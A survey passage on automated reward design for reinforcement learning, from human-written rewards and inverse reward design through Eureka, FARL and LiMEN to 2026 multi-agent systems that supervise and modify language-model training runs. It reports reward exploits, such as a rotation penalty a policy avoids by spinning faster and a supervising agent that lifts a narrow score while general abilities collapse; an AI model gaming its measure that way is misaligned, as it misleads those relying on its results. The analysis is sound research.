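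The intended behaviour was the best policy under 83 per cent of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water drinking earns close to 0.5 points per step. If the food is three steps away, walking back and forth earns about 0.66 per step by a rough count that ignores the discount, so the agent goes to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty again before it arrives on 61 per cent of trips. The average for walking back and forth then falls to about 0.39, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

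Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises their sum. Booth and colleagues note that shaping can be designed to leave the best policy unchanged, for example by taking back the points for progress whenever the agent loses that progress, but that improvised shaping is likely to change it.

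Participants also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one valid in the easy layout, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them abandoned a reward that gave 138,092 hunger-free steps with DDQN for one that gave 1,031.

This was a single small task under time pressure, and professionals with weeks to spend may do better. But real tasks are also much harder to think through than a grid with four numbers. The results also do not favour automatic search over people in every respect, because a search that scores each reward with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters will fit the reward to them, just as the participants did, and it can try hundreds of rewards instead of four.

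### A written reward as evidence

If experts often write the wrong reward, an agent could treat what they wrote as a clue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the agent should infer the true reward from the written one and from the environment the designer had in mind. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the true one and $\tilde M$ the designer's environment, then

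$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\times\text{true return of the behaviour that }\tilde r\text{ produces in }\tilde M\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose designer expected only grass and dirt, and which later meets lava. Suppose the written reward subtracts one point per step and does not mention lava. The robot considers two possible true rewards, one in which lava is harmless and one in which crossing it loses 100 points. The designer's environment contained no lava, so the written reward produces equally good behaviour there under both. The robot therefore has no evidence to change its initial belief, say a 10 per cent chance that the lava penalty is real. Crossing the lava has an expected loss of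 10 points, so the robot takes a detour of six extra steps. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava.

The robot can still rule out certain rewards with some confidence. For example, it can infer that the true reward doesn't favour grass over dirt, because a written reward that avoids grass would then have led to bad behaviour in the designer's environment. In simulated grids, robots that combined this inference with cautious planning avoided lava that nobody had told them about. They also coped when two sensors whose readings had always matched began to differ, by heading for a target that both sensors identified.

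The calculation needs a lot of computing power, because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires working out how a robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations, small grids and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

Booth and colleagues interpret their results as supporting inverse reward design, since many participants' rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But the results also cast some doubt on the method's main assumption, that a reward works in the situations its designer had in mind. The participants knew that the corners would vary, and more than half still wrote a reward that failed in some of the layouts it was meant for. A robot that relied too heavily on those rewards would draw wrong conclusions even about familiar situations.

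The distinction between written and true rewards has remained useful in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, which optimises an approximation. The search methods below, however, optimise the outer measure $F$ as given and make no allowance for anything it leaves out.

### Evolving the weights

The first large reward searches kept a formula that people had written and varied only its weights. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to drive through office buildings using a laser scanner. The Google team called its method AutoRL, which is now the name of the whole field.

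For driving to a nearby point, $F$ was whether the robot arrived. The training reward had six terms: time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance from the nearest obstacle, and arrival. An evolutionary search proposed weights for these terms, trained an agent with each set and scored it with $F$. The team then kept the best reward fixed and searched for the best sizes of the network's layers. This second search used that reward, instead of $F$, to score agents, so any fault in the reward would also have influenced the choice of network. Booth and colleagues suggest that searching for the reward and layer sizes together might work better.

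Training 1,000 agents took 12 days, with 100 running at a time. The team then tested the policies in simulations of three unfamiliar buildings:

| Task | Searched reward and network | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 98.7% success | 88.3% success |
| Driving to a point | 89% success | 86.5% success |

The gain is clear for following a path and small for driving to a point. The new policy also drove smoothly forward, while the hand-tuned robot kept switching between forward and reverse, a difference the success rates do not measure. The switching made the hand-tuned robot's routes longer, and its scanner could not detect obstacles behind it. On a real robot, the policies covered about 240 metres in three runs without a collision. In another test, with a person and a dog, the only failures involved obstacles that the scanner could not detect, such as human feet.

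The winning weights are easy to read but can be hard to interpret individually. When driving to a point, the robot loses 0.12 points for a collision, less than the 0.45 it loses every fifth of a second, and gains 16 for arriving. When following a path, it loses 34 points for a collision. The reward for driving to a point also adds 0.67 points at every step for each metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle, which probably does more than the collision penalty to keep it away from walls. Someone who overlooked this term might expect the robot to be reckless in that task.

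For following a path, $F$ was the share of waypoints the robot reached, and the search also tuned how close the robot had to come for a waypoint to count. Under the paper's definition, the search could therefore raise $F$ just by widening that radius. It settled on a modest 37 centimetres, and the tests in new buildings provide a separate check. Even so, the example shows how easily a search can be given control over part of the outer measure.

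### Reward search against hyperparameter search

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether computation is better used to tune the reward or the hyperparameters. They compared two searches on four simulated robot tasks (Ant, Walker, Humanoid, and a Humanoid that has to stand up). One search changed the three or four weights in each task's standard reward and left the hyperparameters at their defaults, while the other tuned the hyperparameters and kept the standard reward. Each search could train up to 1,000 agents, with either SAC or PPO.

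With SAC, reward search did better than hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks. With PPO, it did better on the Walker and the Humanoid but worse on the other two. The differences were fairly small on the simpler tasks, but with SAC the Humanoid's result for distance travelled was 489 per cent better than with tuned hyperparameters.

The comparison is weaker evidence for reward search than that figure suggests. Reward search had three or four numbers to find, while the paper lists seven hyperparameters for SAC and eleven for PPO, and a smaller space is easier to search thoroughly. Faust and colleagues also do not report retraining the winners on new seeds, so luck may have inflated the best results of both searches. They call for a more in-depth analysis. Still, the result is a good reason to include the reward in a search when the budget allows.

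The reward found by a search can depend strongly on the reinforcement learning algorithm, as the weights for the Ant show. Surviving a whole episode was initially worth as much as walking 50 metres. With distance as the outer measure, the search reduced this to about 3 metres with SAC and 23 metres with PPO.

The choice of $F$ mattered too. Faust and colleagues ran each search twice, once with a simple measure such as distance or height and once with the standard return. In the standing-up task, neither measure led the SAC agent to do quite what a person would mean by standing up. When they scored the task by height, the agent rose steadily to just above kneeling. With the standard return, it stood up fully but then fell and stood up again in a loop.

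### Eureka

A search over weights can't add a term that nobody thought of. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed this limit by having a language model write the whole reward as a *reward program*, a piece of code that calculates the training reward. The system works in rounds:

1. A person supplies a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent can observe, and an outer measure $F$.
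2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each must return the total reward and a list of its separate components.
3. A fast simulator trains a policy with each program, using PPO with fixed hyperparameters.
4. The system scores every policy with $F$ and keeps the best program.
5. It writes a report on that program's training, with the value of each component and of $F$ at regular intervals.
6. GPT-4 receives the program and the report, along with general advice, and writes 16 new programs. For example, the advice is to rescale, rewrite or drop a component whose value hardly changes during training.

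After five rounds, the search returns the best program found at any point. The team ran five independent searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 programs, so each task took up to 400 training runs. That is fewer than the 1,000 runs in the earlier weight searches, even though a program can take far more forms than a list of weights. Fewer runs are enough because GPT-4 proposes mostly sensible candidates, and its first 16 programs always included at least one that ran. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so all five took at most 960 GPU-hours.

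In one report, on the Humanoid, the reward component for upright posture stayed at about 3.3 throughout training while the component for speed rose from 1 to about 200. GPT-4's analysis was that posture had little influence, and its revised program rescaled both components and added a penalty for wasted energy. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Each program got only one training run during the search, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

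Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as running with the Ant or opening a cabinet, and twenty required two robotic hands to throw, catch, pour or stack things. The team compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 per cent, which the paper's summary reports as the share on which Eureka outperformed experts. The average improvement was 52 per cent, after the team capped extreme scores.

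The winning programs got five fresh training runs before the final comparison, which guards against lucky winners. The human rewards had an advantage because the hyperparameters had been tuned to work with them. Eureka had the advantages of up to 400 attempts at each task and of choosing its programs by the same $F$ that decided the result. The people who wrote the original rewards may also have cared about things outside $F$, such as a natural gait.

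Two further tests showed that feedback improved the search. Removing the component values from the reports lowered the average score on the standard tasks by 28.6 per cent. Writing 32 programs at once gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16, so the benefit of feedback did not come only from making more attempts.

Eureka could also start from a reward that a person had written. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, this raised the success rate from 11 to 91 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. With a Eureka reward, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen between its fingers. It first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then to follow a fixed sequence of them, with the same reward in both stages. A policy trained on the full sequence from the start never completed one spin.

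*Text2Reward*, also from 2023, takes a similar approach, and its language model revises the reward using comments from people who watch the robot. *DrEureka* (2024) extends Eureka to real robots. Its language model also chooses how much to vary physical properties such as friction during training, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Its best-known result is a four-legged robot that balances on a yoga ball. Systems from 2025 and 2026 search for the reward together with the rest of the learning set-up.

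### What people still write and read

With Eureka, a person no longer writes the training reward but still writes $F$ and the task description, both of which can be very short. For the Ant, $F$ is the distance moved since the previous step, and for many of the two-handed tasks it only records whether an object is within a few centimetres of its target. Anything else a person might care about, such as wear on the joints or how the robot moves, affects the result only if GPT-4 happens to include it in the reward and the search keeps it.

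Ma and colleagues tested a version of Eureka that gives people more influence. GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round, and a person watched the trained Humanoid and described in ordinary language what was wrong. The first policy moved by squat jumps, the second walked like a duck with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. The team then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research videos of the final policy and of the original best Eureka policy. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a bit more slowly and so scored lower on $F$, which measures only speed.

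In the fourth round the person objected to the program itself, because GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso it had added in the third. GPT-4 put it back. Someone who judged only by the videos would not have noticed the problem until the duck walk returned, and might not have known why it had.

This person did not comment on another fault in the same series of programs. In the second round, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The code counts feet off the ground across all the simulated robots training at once and subtracts the total from every robot's reward. A robot that keeps its feet down therefore loses reward when the others jump, and the penalty carries almost no information about its own behaviour.

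GPT-4's explanations can't replace reading the code either. For a robotic hand that turns an object, it added what it described as a penalty for large rotation speeds. For a speed $\omega$ above 5, the code subtracts

$$e^{-10(\omega-5)}$$

The penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6. The hand can therefore avoid the penalty by spinning the object faster. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the search kept the program. The mistake would not have shown up in $F$, which counts successful turns.

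A reviewer can read the winning program, since most are only a few dozen lines long, but reading all 400 candidates for a task would take more than 30 hours at five minutes each. Comparing the winner with a human-written reward helps little, because Eureka's rewards were often only weakly correlated with the human ones. In a few cases they tended to be high where the human reward was low, and still produced better scores. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the program rewards and watch the policy it produces.

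The parts that people still write need checking too. For the two-handed task DoorOpenInward, $F$ counts a success when the distance between the door handles is more than 0.5, which seems to mean that the door is open. But the description the team gave GPT-4 asks for an open door to be closed. A mistake in $F$ would matter more than one in the description, because the search would favour whatever satisfied $F$.

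*REvolve* (2024) changes $F$. GPT-4 still writes and combines the reward programs, for tasks that include simulated driving, but human feedback provides the scores that determine which programs survive. This suits qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as good driving. However, the search also takes people's time, and they judge the behaviour they are shown rather than the code that produced it.

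## Designing the whole learning set-up with language models, 2025 and 2026

A reward that works with one algorithm can fail with another, as Booth's team found with the hunger and thirst task, yet Eureka keeps the algorithm, its settings and the agent's inputs fixed. FARL, a system from Jin and colleagues in October 2026, designs the whole learning set-up. While developing it, Jin's team compared two algorithms, A2C and PPO, on DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to the exit. Both algorithms used the same inputs and the same reward program. All five A2C runs learned to finish the task, but only one of the five PPO runs did.

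A reward search that always trained with PPO would have scored this reward at 20 per cent and might well have discarded it. Four hyperparameters changed along with the algorithm, so the switch to A2C may not explain all of the improvement, but an ordinary reward search would have kept those hyperparameters fixed too.

An agent's inputs can also hinder its learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LiMEN, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes one program that turns the simulator's raw data into the agent's inputs and another that calculates the reward. LiMEN trains agents on each pair of programs with PPO, scores them using a success measure supplied by a person, and has Claude revise the better pairs. The team ran this search on three grid-world puzzles and two robot tasks, then repeated it changing only the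 reward or only the inputs. They retrained the winner of each search on ten seeds.

Searching for the reward alone gave 19 per cent success on the medium puzzle and 1 per cent on the hard one, while the joint search reached 99 and 85 per cent. The default inputs did not explicitly include the objects' relative positions, and a better reward could not make up for that. On a task where a robot arm had to follow a moving target, the joint search reached 45 per cent, but searching for the inputs alone failed completely because the fixed reward gave the arm too little to learn from.

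But reward search alone reached 70 per cent on the same arm. The joint search had to cover a much larger space, also with only 30 candidates, and Jaswal's team suspects it chose needlessly complicated inputs. On the hard puzzle, two of five repeated joint searches found designs with success rates of 76 and 69 per cent, and the other three never reached 10 per cent. The 85 per cent comes from retraining the best design from the most successful of these searches.

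### Agent²: one stage after another

*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) divides the design work into two stages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 first redesigns the task's inputs, actions and reward. It then keeps that design and chooses the algorithm, the network and the hyperparameters. In tests on simulated robots, driving and cooperative games, the first stage improved the results in 83 per cent of cases, and the second brought further gains in 67 per cent.

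The largest gain was 55 per cent, for the TD3 algorithm on the Ant task, where the score rose in the first stage from 3,854, in a run with default settings, to 5,981. The gain is 24 per cent when measured against the benchmark score of 4,823 for the same code library.

Because the order is fixed, the search can lose a reward that would work well with a different algorithm. The first stage tests each reward with the algorithm in place at the time, and the second stage never revisits the rejected ones. If the first stage had tested the DoorKey reward with PPO, it would probably have rejected the reward before the second stage could try it with A2C.

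### How FARL searches

FARL keeps the inputs, the reward, the algorithm, its settings, the method of exploration and the length of training open throughout the search. It works in a loop:

1. Random actions and a short exploratory training run show what the agent can affect and which events are hard to reach.
2. A language model writes programs for the inputs and the reward, and proposes algorithms and settings. FARL stores these parts separately, so it can try any reward with any compatible algorithm.
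3. Many combinations get a very short trial. This only checks that they run, so a design with no successes can continue.
4. Selected designs get longer trials. A design can earn one by scoring well, by still improving, or by serving as the control in a comparison.
5. The language model examines the training records and proposes an explanation for a failure. It also predicts what a particular change should do, and names a result that would count against the explanation.
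6. FARL tests the prediction and stores the result with the conditions of the test. It then returns to step 2.

The budget resembles successive halving, except that a low score alone does not eliminate a design. Some such limit on training is necessary because there are too many possible designs to train them all in full. In the last round of the Ant search, FARL had 5 sets of inputs, 18 rewards, 3 algorithms and 4 kinds of exploration, which allow up to 1,080 combinations even without varying the hyperparameters. Training them all for a million steps with five seeds would take 5.4 billion steps, whereas FARL trained 121 designs to that length.

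### When early scores mislead

Three DoorKey candidates show why FARL is slow to discard designs. Each trained for 300,000 steps on the same five seeds. The figures are the average share of training episodes in which the agent reached the exit.

The first candidate, which used PPO, was at 79.9 per cent after 75,000 steps but had fallen to 5.2 per cent by the end. The second, which also used PPO, stayed near 60 per cent and varied widely between seeds. The third, which used A2C, started at 8.0 per cent, reached 99.5 per cent after 150,000 steps and stayed close to that. A search that kept only the early leader would have chosen the candidate that finished worst. Jin's team then trained the third design on five new seeds for a million steps each, and it completed all 125 test episodes.

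*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem within a single training run. Its method chooses when to use each of a few existing rewards and does not write new ones. To compare the rewards, it copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and scores all the copies with the same measure. On FrankaCabinet, a simulated task, the rankings were unstable while the agent was still weak, and one reward consistently ranked first only later in training.

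Starting with an easier reward and then switching to a stricter one raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389. Direct training on the stricter reward reached 0.339 when it got the extra steps that RHyVE uses for its comparisons, so additional training may explain much of the higher peak. It explains less of the difference in final scores, which were 0.163 with the switch and 0.019 with the longer direct training. Doubling the warm-up on the easier reward lowered the peak to 0.233, and no single schedule suited every set of rewards.

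### A prediction that failed

The best record of FARL's diagnoses comes from Adroit Hand Relocate, a task in which a simulated hand must lift an object, carry it to a target and keep it there for five steps. Partway through the search, the hand could reach and lift the object but often failed to carry it. FARL compared 14 of the better attempts with two worse ones, then proposed cutting the inputs from 111 to 104 by removing seven computed features, such as the distance from the palm to the object. It predicted that this would improve carrying.

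FARL trained both versions with the same reward, algorithm, settings and seeds. The hand carried the object successfully in 60.1 per cent of episodes with 111 inputs and in 38.4 per cent with 104. FARL recorded the prediction as falsified but kept both versions for later tests.

That was sensible, because three seeds are weak evidence here. The share of episodes that ended in full success was:

| Inputs | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
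|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.7% | 97.3% | 74.7% |
| 104 | 1.3% | 92.3% | 12.3% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the last seed. In the next round, FARL changed the settings of SAC, the learning algorithm, and success rose to 97.1 per cent with 111 inputs and 90.9 per cent with 104. The settings mattered much more than the seven features. One round later, FARL tried the 111 inputs with other settings, including a learning rate about four times as high, and none of the three runs ever succeeded.

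FARL's main result on this task, 97.1 per cent, comes from the best of ten configurations that trained for five million steps per policy, and the tests that produced this figure also guided the choice of configuration. All three runs exceeded 93 per cent, so luck is very unlikely to explain the lead over methods that scored zero. But Jin and colleagues report no results for the winning configuration on new random seeds, and the failures under nearby settings suggest that someone who adapts this design to a slightly different hand may have to search again.

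### What the results cost

Jin's team compared FARL with Eureka and LiMEN on four tasks. The methods had to work without the benchmarks' expert-designed rewards on the first three tasks, but could use them on the hand task. FARL's winning reward for that task includes half of the benchmark's reward, plus extra points for keeping hold of the object and bringing it near the target. The last three columns give training steps in millions, including those used in the search.

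| Task | FARL | Eureka | LiMEN | FARL steps | Eureka steps | LiMEN steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 85 | 30 |
| Ant | 346 m | 94 m | 90 m | 1,901 | 425 | 900 |
| Door-Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 | 83 | 195 |
| Hand Relocate | 97% | 0% | 0% | 408 | 110 | 55 |

On DoorKey, Eureka's agent picked up the key in 88.0 per cent of episodes and opened the door in 84.8 per cent, but it never walked out, so Eureka scored zero. With the experts' rewards and fuller information about the grid, Eureka completed 92 per cent of episodes, and the other two systems completed all of them.

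FARL won on DoorKey without training more than Eureka, but it used about eleven times as much text from language models (2.8 million tokens against 0.25 million). On Door-Open, a robot-arm task, it matched the other methods with far less training.

The Ant result is harder to judge because FARL used about four and a half times as many steps as Eureka and trained each final policy for ten million steps, compared with Eureka's five million. The longer final training explains little of the lead, since the Ant trained with FARL's design already walked 313 metres after five million steps. The larger search may explain more. FARL's search had used roughly 1,280 million steps, three times Eureka's total, when its winning design became the eleventh of 121 to finish in the last round. Nobody has tested Eureka with that many steps. LiMEN had twice Eureka's step budget and did no better, so extra steps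 alone do not guarantee a better result.

Counting steps also understates FARL's computation relative to Eureka's. FARL's chosen SAC designs update the network once per step, while Eureka's PPO, which makes ten passes through its data in batches of 64, updates it about once every six steps.

A larger problem is that both rivals had to use PPO with fixed settings. At one million steps, the Ant walked 7.4 metres with the best of FARL's 42 PPO designs and 273 metres with its best SAC design. Much of FARL's lead may therefore come from being free to choose SAC. This supports searching over algorithms, but it is weak evidence on whether the diagnoses and the memory helped. Choosing SAC was not enough by itself, since results with FARL's SAC designs ranged from 273 metres forwards to 4 metres backwards.

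Jin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each mechanism by removing it. On the Ant, none of the three reduced versions got further than 2.4 metres. But those searches used between 8 and 57 million steps, compared with 1,826 million for the full search, so the smaller budgets could account for the whole difference. On DoorKey, a version without the rules that protect diverse designs also reached 100 per cent, using 5.6 million search steps compared with 72.8 million for the full search.

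The hand total leaves out an earlier search in August, which used about 43 million steps in its shorter trials. The later search did not reuse designs from the August search, but the researchers presumably learned from it.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, made a more even comparison by giving every method the same number of candidates to test. Their system, ARBO, searches only for rewards and leaves the learning algorithm fixed. Its language-model agent can consult the full record of past candidates, including failures, but can't run the evaluator or alter its results. On ten tasks with two robotic hands, ARBO's success rate was 29.9 per cent higher than the average of five other search methods, though the best of the five would be a harder test. Li's team also found that, in a more conventional search, 77 per cent of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best so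 far nor appeared in a later prompt. This partly supports FARL's practice of remembering failures.

### Letting a model judge the behaviour

FARL, LiMEN and ARBO all rely on somebody to supply the outer measure by which results are judged. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that automates part of that judgement. RDA writes reward programs and keeps the algorithm, SAC, fixed. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, analyses videos of the trained policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and then revises both the subtasks and the reward.

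In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package with its hands. Under an early policy, the robot always delivered the package, but by leaning its torso against it. The success rate could not show this fault, but GPT-5 detected it in the videos and changed the reward so that pushing counted only with both hands on the package. The rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search.

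Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka's averaged 0.47, though RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. Lee's team trained both methods' policies with SAC, so the difference doesn't come from the learning algorithm. But the ratings came from another language model, GPT-4.1, and people might have disagreed with them. GPT-5 also rewrites the subtasks between rounds, so a higher score in a later round may partly reflect a different standard.

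Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy*, also from 2026, automates still more of the judgement. The user types a request such as "do a backflip" and picks the simulated robot, the number of training steps, the maximum number of rounds and a pass mark. Language models write the reward and a separate program to judge the result. PPO trains the policies, and a model that watches video provides a second assessment. If the policy fails, a language model revises the reward and can adjust the hyperparameters. If the models misinterpret the request, the reward and the judging program can contain the same mistake, which a high score from that program would not reveal. The video check helps only if its model interprets the request correctly.

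### What FARL's authors supplied

Jin and colleagues describe FARL as fully automated, but for each task they still provided:

- **The task:** a working simulation and a description of the goal.
- **The interface:** the meaning of every available input and action.
- **The evaluator:** the outer measure, fixed before the search.
- **Milestones:** tests for intermediate steps, where the task needed them.
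- **Access rules:** which information the generated programs could use.
- **The budget:** the lengths of the trials, the number of seeds and the rules for stopping.

Some of this is expert knowledge. Even without expert rewards, the Ant came with 27 inputs selected by the benchmark's designers, and FARL's exploratory training run on DoorKey could use the benchmark's own reward. For the hand, a lift counted only if the object was more than 4 centimetres up and within 12 centimetres of the palm for five steps in a row. FARL used such milestones to identify carrying as the part to fix.

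The evaluator for the Ant also does not measure effort, which the standard reward penalises. FARL's winning reward includes terms that add points for sending different commands to different motors. If four motors push at full torque one way and the other four push equally hard the other way, the standard reward subtracts 4 points per step for effort, while these terms can add about 0.28.

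## Agents that supervise the training of language models, 2026

FARL trains many small policies and compares the results. Teams that train large language models can rarely do this, because one run may use hundreds of GPUs for two weeks. They usually start from a recipe that has worked before and correct it while the model trains.

Much of that work consists of monitoring the run. Researchers follow curves of the average reward, the size of the updates and the randomness of the model's answers, which often show trouble before the run fails. They also read samples of the answers, because a falling reward can mean either that the model is getting worse or that the grader is wrong. If the reference answer is 0.5 and the grader rejects ½, training pushes the model away from a correct answer until somebody fixes the code. Runs also crash, for example because a machine stops responding or a calculation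 produces NaN ("not a number"), which can spread through the whole network. Somebody then has to find the cause and restart from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

In 2026 several teams handed this work to language-model agents. Meituan's AutoRL system, from November, follows the researcher's routine most closely.

### From a warning to a change

Tang and colleagues divide the supervision among eight agents. All of them run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions and conversation.

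| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Train Perceptor | watches losses, gradients and numerical errors |
| Rollout Perceptor | reads the model's answers and the rewards they earn |
| Eval Perceptor | follows the score on a fixed set of test problems |
| Efficiency Perceptor | watches for slow, stalled or crashed jobs |
| Tuner | proposes adjustments to existing settings |
| Innovator | proposes different mechanisms |
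| Reviewer | looks for faults in the code and for counterexamples |
| Orchestrator | decides, applies changes and restarts the run |

A change goes through these steps:

1. The four Perceptors file reports. If none of them finds a problem, training simply continues.
2. If one does, the system freezes the evidence, and the Tuner, Innovator and Reviewer each write a diagnosis without seeing the others'.
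3. They then criticise, merge and withdraw proposals for up to five rounds. They can test code on ordinary processors, for example by running stored answers through a revised grader, but they can't start extra training runs.
4. Each of the three ranks the surviving proposals. With three left, a first place earns three points and a last place one. If two agents rank them A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C, then A gets 8 points, B 7 and C 3. The top two go to a vote, which the majority decides.
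5. The Orchestrator approves, postpones or rejects the winner, or asks for more evidence.
6. Settings that the running program can reload take effect between two training steps. For other changes, the Orchestrator stops the run and resumes from a checkpoint with the new code.
7. The Perceptors watch the result, and the Orchestrator can withdraw the change.

In one discussion, the agents proposed to stop penalising answers that exceeded the length limit, but the proposed code would also have dropped the repetition penalty whenever a certain lookup failed. The Reviewer traced the fault, and the Tuner corrected it before the change went live. Tang's team later ran both versions on a repetitive answer with a starting score of 1.0 and a repetition penalty of 0.7. The answer scored 1.0 with the faulty version and 0.3 with the corrected one.

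The vote has less influence than the procedure suggests, because a single agent, the Orchestrator, makes the final decision on changes to the live run. The recommendation in that discussion did not become final because metadata was missing, so the Orchestrator reviewed it directly and the change went ahead. On another occasion, the Orchestrator rejected a unanimous recommendation because the scores were still rising.

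### What one run of each kind can show

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 17,390 mathematical problems with GRPO. In one run, the recipe stayed fixed. Meituan's system supervised a second run, and Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, supervised a third. Both supervisors used the same language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The table gives percentages of correct answers on five of the nine tests.

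| Test | Starting model | Fixed recipe | Codex | Meituan's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 25.00 | 46.67 | 50.00 | 66.67 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 18.44 | 27.00 | 16.06 | 36.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 55.88 | 57.93 | 37.73 | 59.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 43.43 | 44.70 | 45.33 | 47.22 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.55 | 63.55 | 31.80 | 65.25 |

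Meituan's system came first on all nine. Its most striking result, on AIME 2024, is one of the weaker pieces of evidence. The test has 30 problems and each model answered them four times, so the scores of 66.67 and 46.67 per cent represent 80 and 56 correct answers out of 120. AIME 2024 was also part of the 190-problem score that the agents followed during training, so they could keep changes that raised it. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems and was not part of that score, so the lead there, 36.75 per cent against 27.00, is better evidence that the model had improved at mathematics.

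Tang and colleagues report one training run for each method. The system's wins on nine tests all come from the same trained model, so they are not independent confirmations, and nobody knows how much of the lead would remain with a different random seed. With Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, the gains in mathematics were less consistent. The system beat the fixed recipe by 8.33 points on AIME 2025 but only tied on HMMT 2025, another competition.

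It is also unclear which part of the system helped. Its best result on the 190-problem score was 41.58 per cent, compared with 32.11 for Codex. When the team replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with another language model, GLM-5.2, the system's best result fell to 32.89 per cent, only three more correct answers out of 380 than Codex. The choice of supervising model may therefore matter more than the division into roles.

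Meituan's system can change settings without a restart, which may explain much of the remaining difference. Codex restarted the run for every change, and 122 of its 273 training steps repeated earlier ones, while Meituan's system repeated none. A useful further test would give a single agent the same ability to change settings during a run, and compare the two supervisors at equal language-model use as well as equal training steps.

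### Damage outside the score

Codex improved the AIME 2024 result slightly, with four more correct answers than the fixed recipe. In the same run, MMLU-Pro fell from the starting model's 55.88 per cent to 37.73, and MBPP fell by about half. The score that Codex was following did not reflect these declines. It was based on 190 problems, all from mathematics competitions, and its best value was slightly above the fixed recipe's.

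The model may have kept its knowledge, since its score on GPQA-Diamond rose by two points. Unlike the GPQA-Diamond prompts, those for MMLU-Pro and MBPP contain worked examples, so the model may have become worse at handling prompts with examples, which a user would still have noticed.

It is also unclear whether Codex's changes caused the damage. Training Qwen3-1.7B with the fixed recipe, which no agent had changed, cut its MBPP score from 33.20 to 10.95 per cent. Narrow training in mathematics evidently carries this risk even without an agent. It would take repeated runs to find out whether an agent makes the damage more likely.

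Meituan's system improved general knowledge and programming at both model sizes, but its agents were not working to protect these abilities. The team tested them separately, on selected checkpoints, so the Perceptors would not have detected a collapse in the scores. Adding a few hundred questions from unrelated subjects to the regular evaluation would have made a collapse detectable, but would also have slowed evaluation.

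### A flawed recipe and eleven failures

The team also tested whether the agents could correct a poor training recipe. They trained LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from Meituan, on mathematics with a crude grader and without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Agents supervised one run, while the other kept the recipe unchanged. Both started at about 65 per cent. After 64 steps, the supervised run had reached 73.16 per cent and the other had fallen to 56.05 per cent.

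The agents first corrected how the grader matched multiple-choice options, at step 3. By step 10 they had also fixed how it handled answers with several values and mathematical notation. They introduced the drift penalty at step 22 and made it ten times stronger at step 27. They made all these changes without a restart, and the grader used for the evaluation stayed the same.

The 17-point gap is probably too large to be all luck, even with one run on each side. But the experiment compared supervision by agents with no supervision. An engineer who saw the score falling would probably have stepped in too, and the experiment can't show whether the agents did so sooner or better than an engineer would have.

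The longest test, also on LongCat-Flash-Lite, lasted 14.7 days on 224 GPUs. The model learned to repair software in attempts of up to 400 turns. Training failed 11 times and resumed every time. The share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt rose from 52.29 per cent to a peak of 65.13 and ended at 63.20, but there was no comparison run.

The log of failures lists only four of the 11 recoveries as directed by an agent. It lists the other seven as plain restarts from a checkpoint, which a simple script can often manage. Those seven took between 37 and 46 minutes each. The longest recovery took almost five hours, during which the agents tightened the limits on how far an update could shift the policy.

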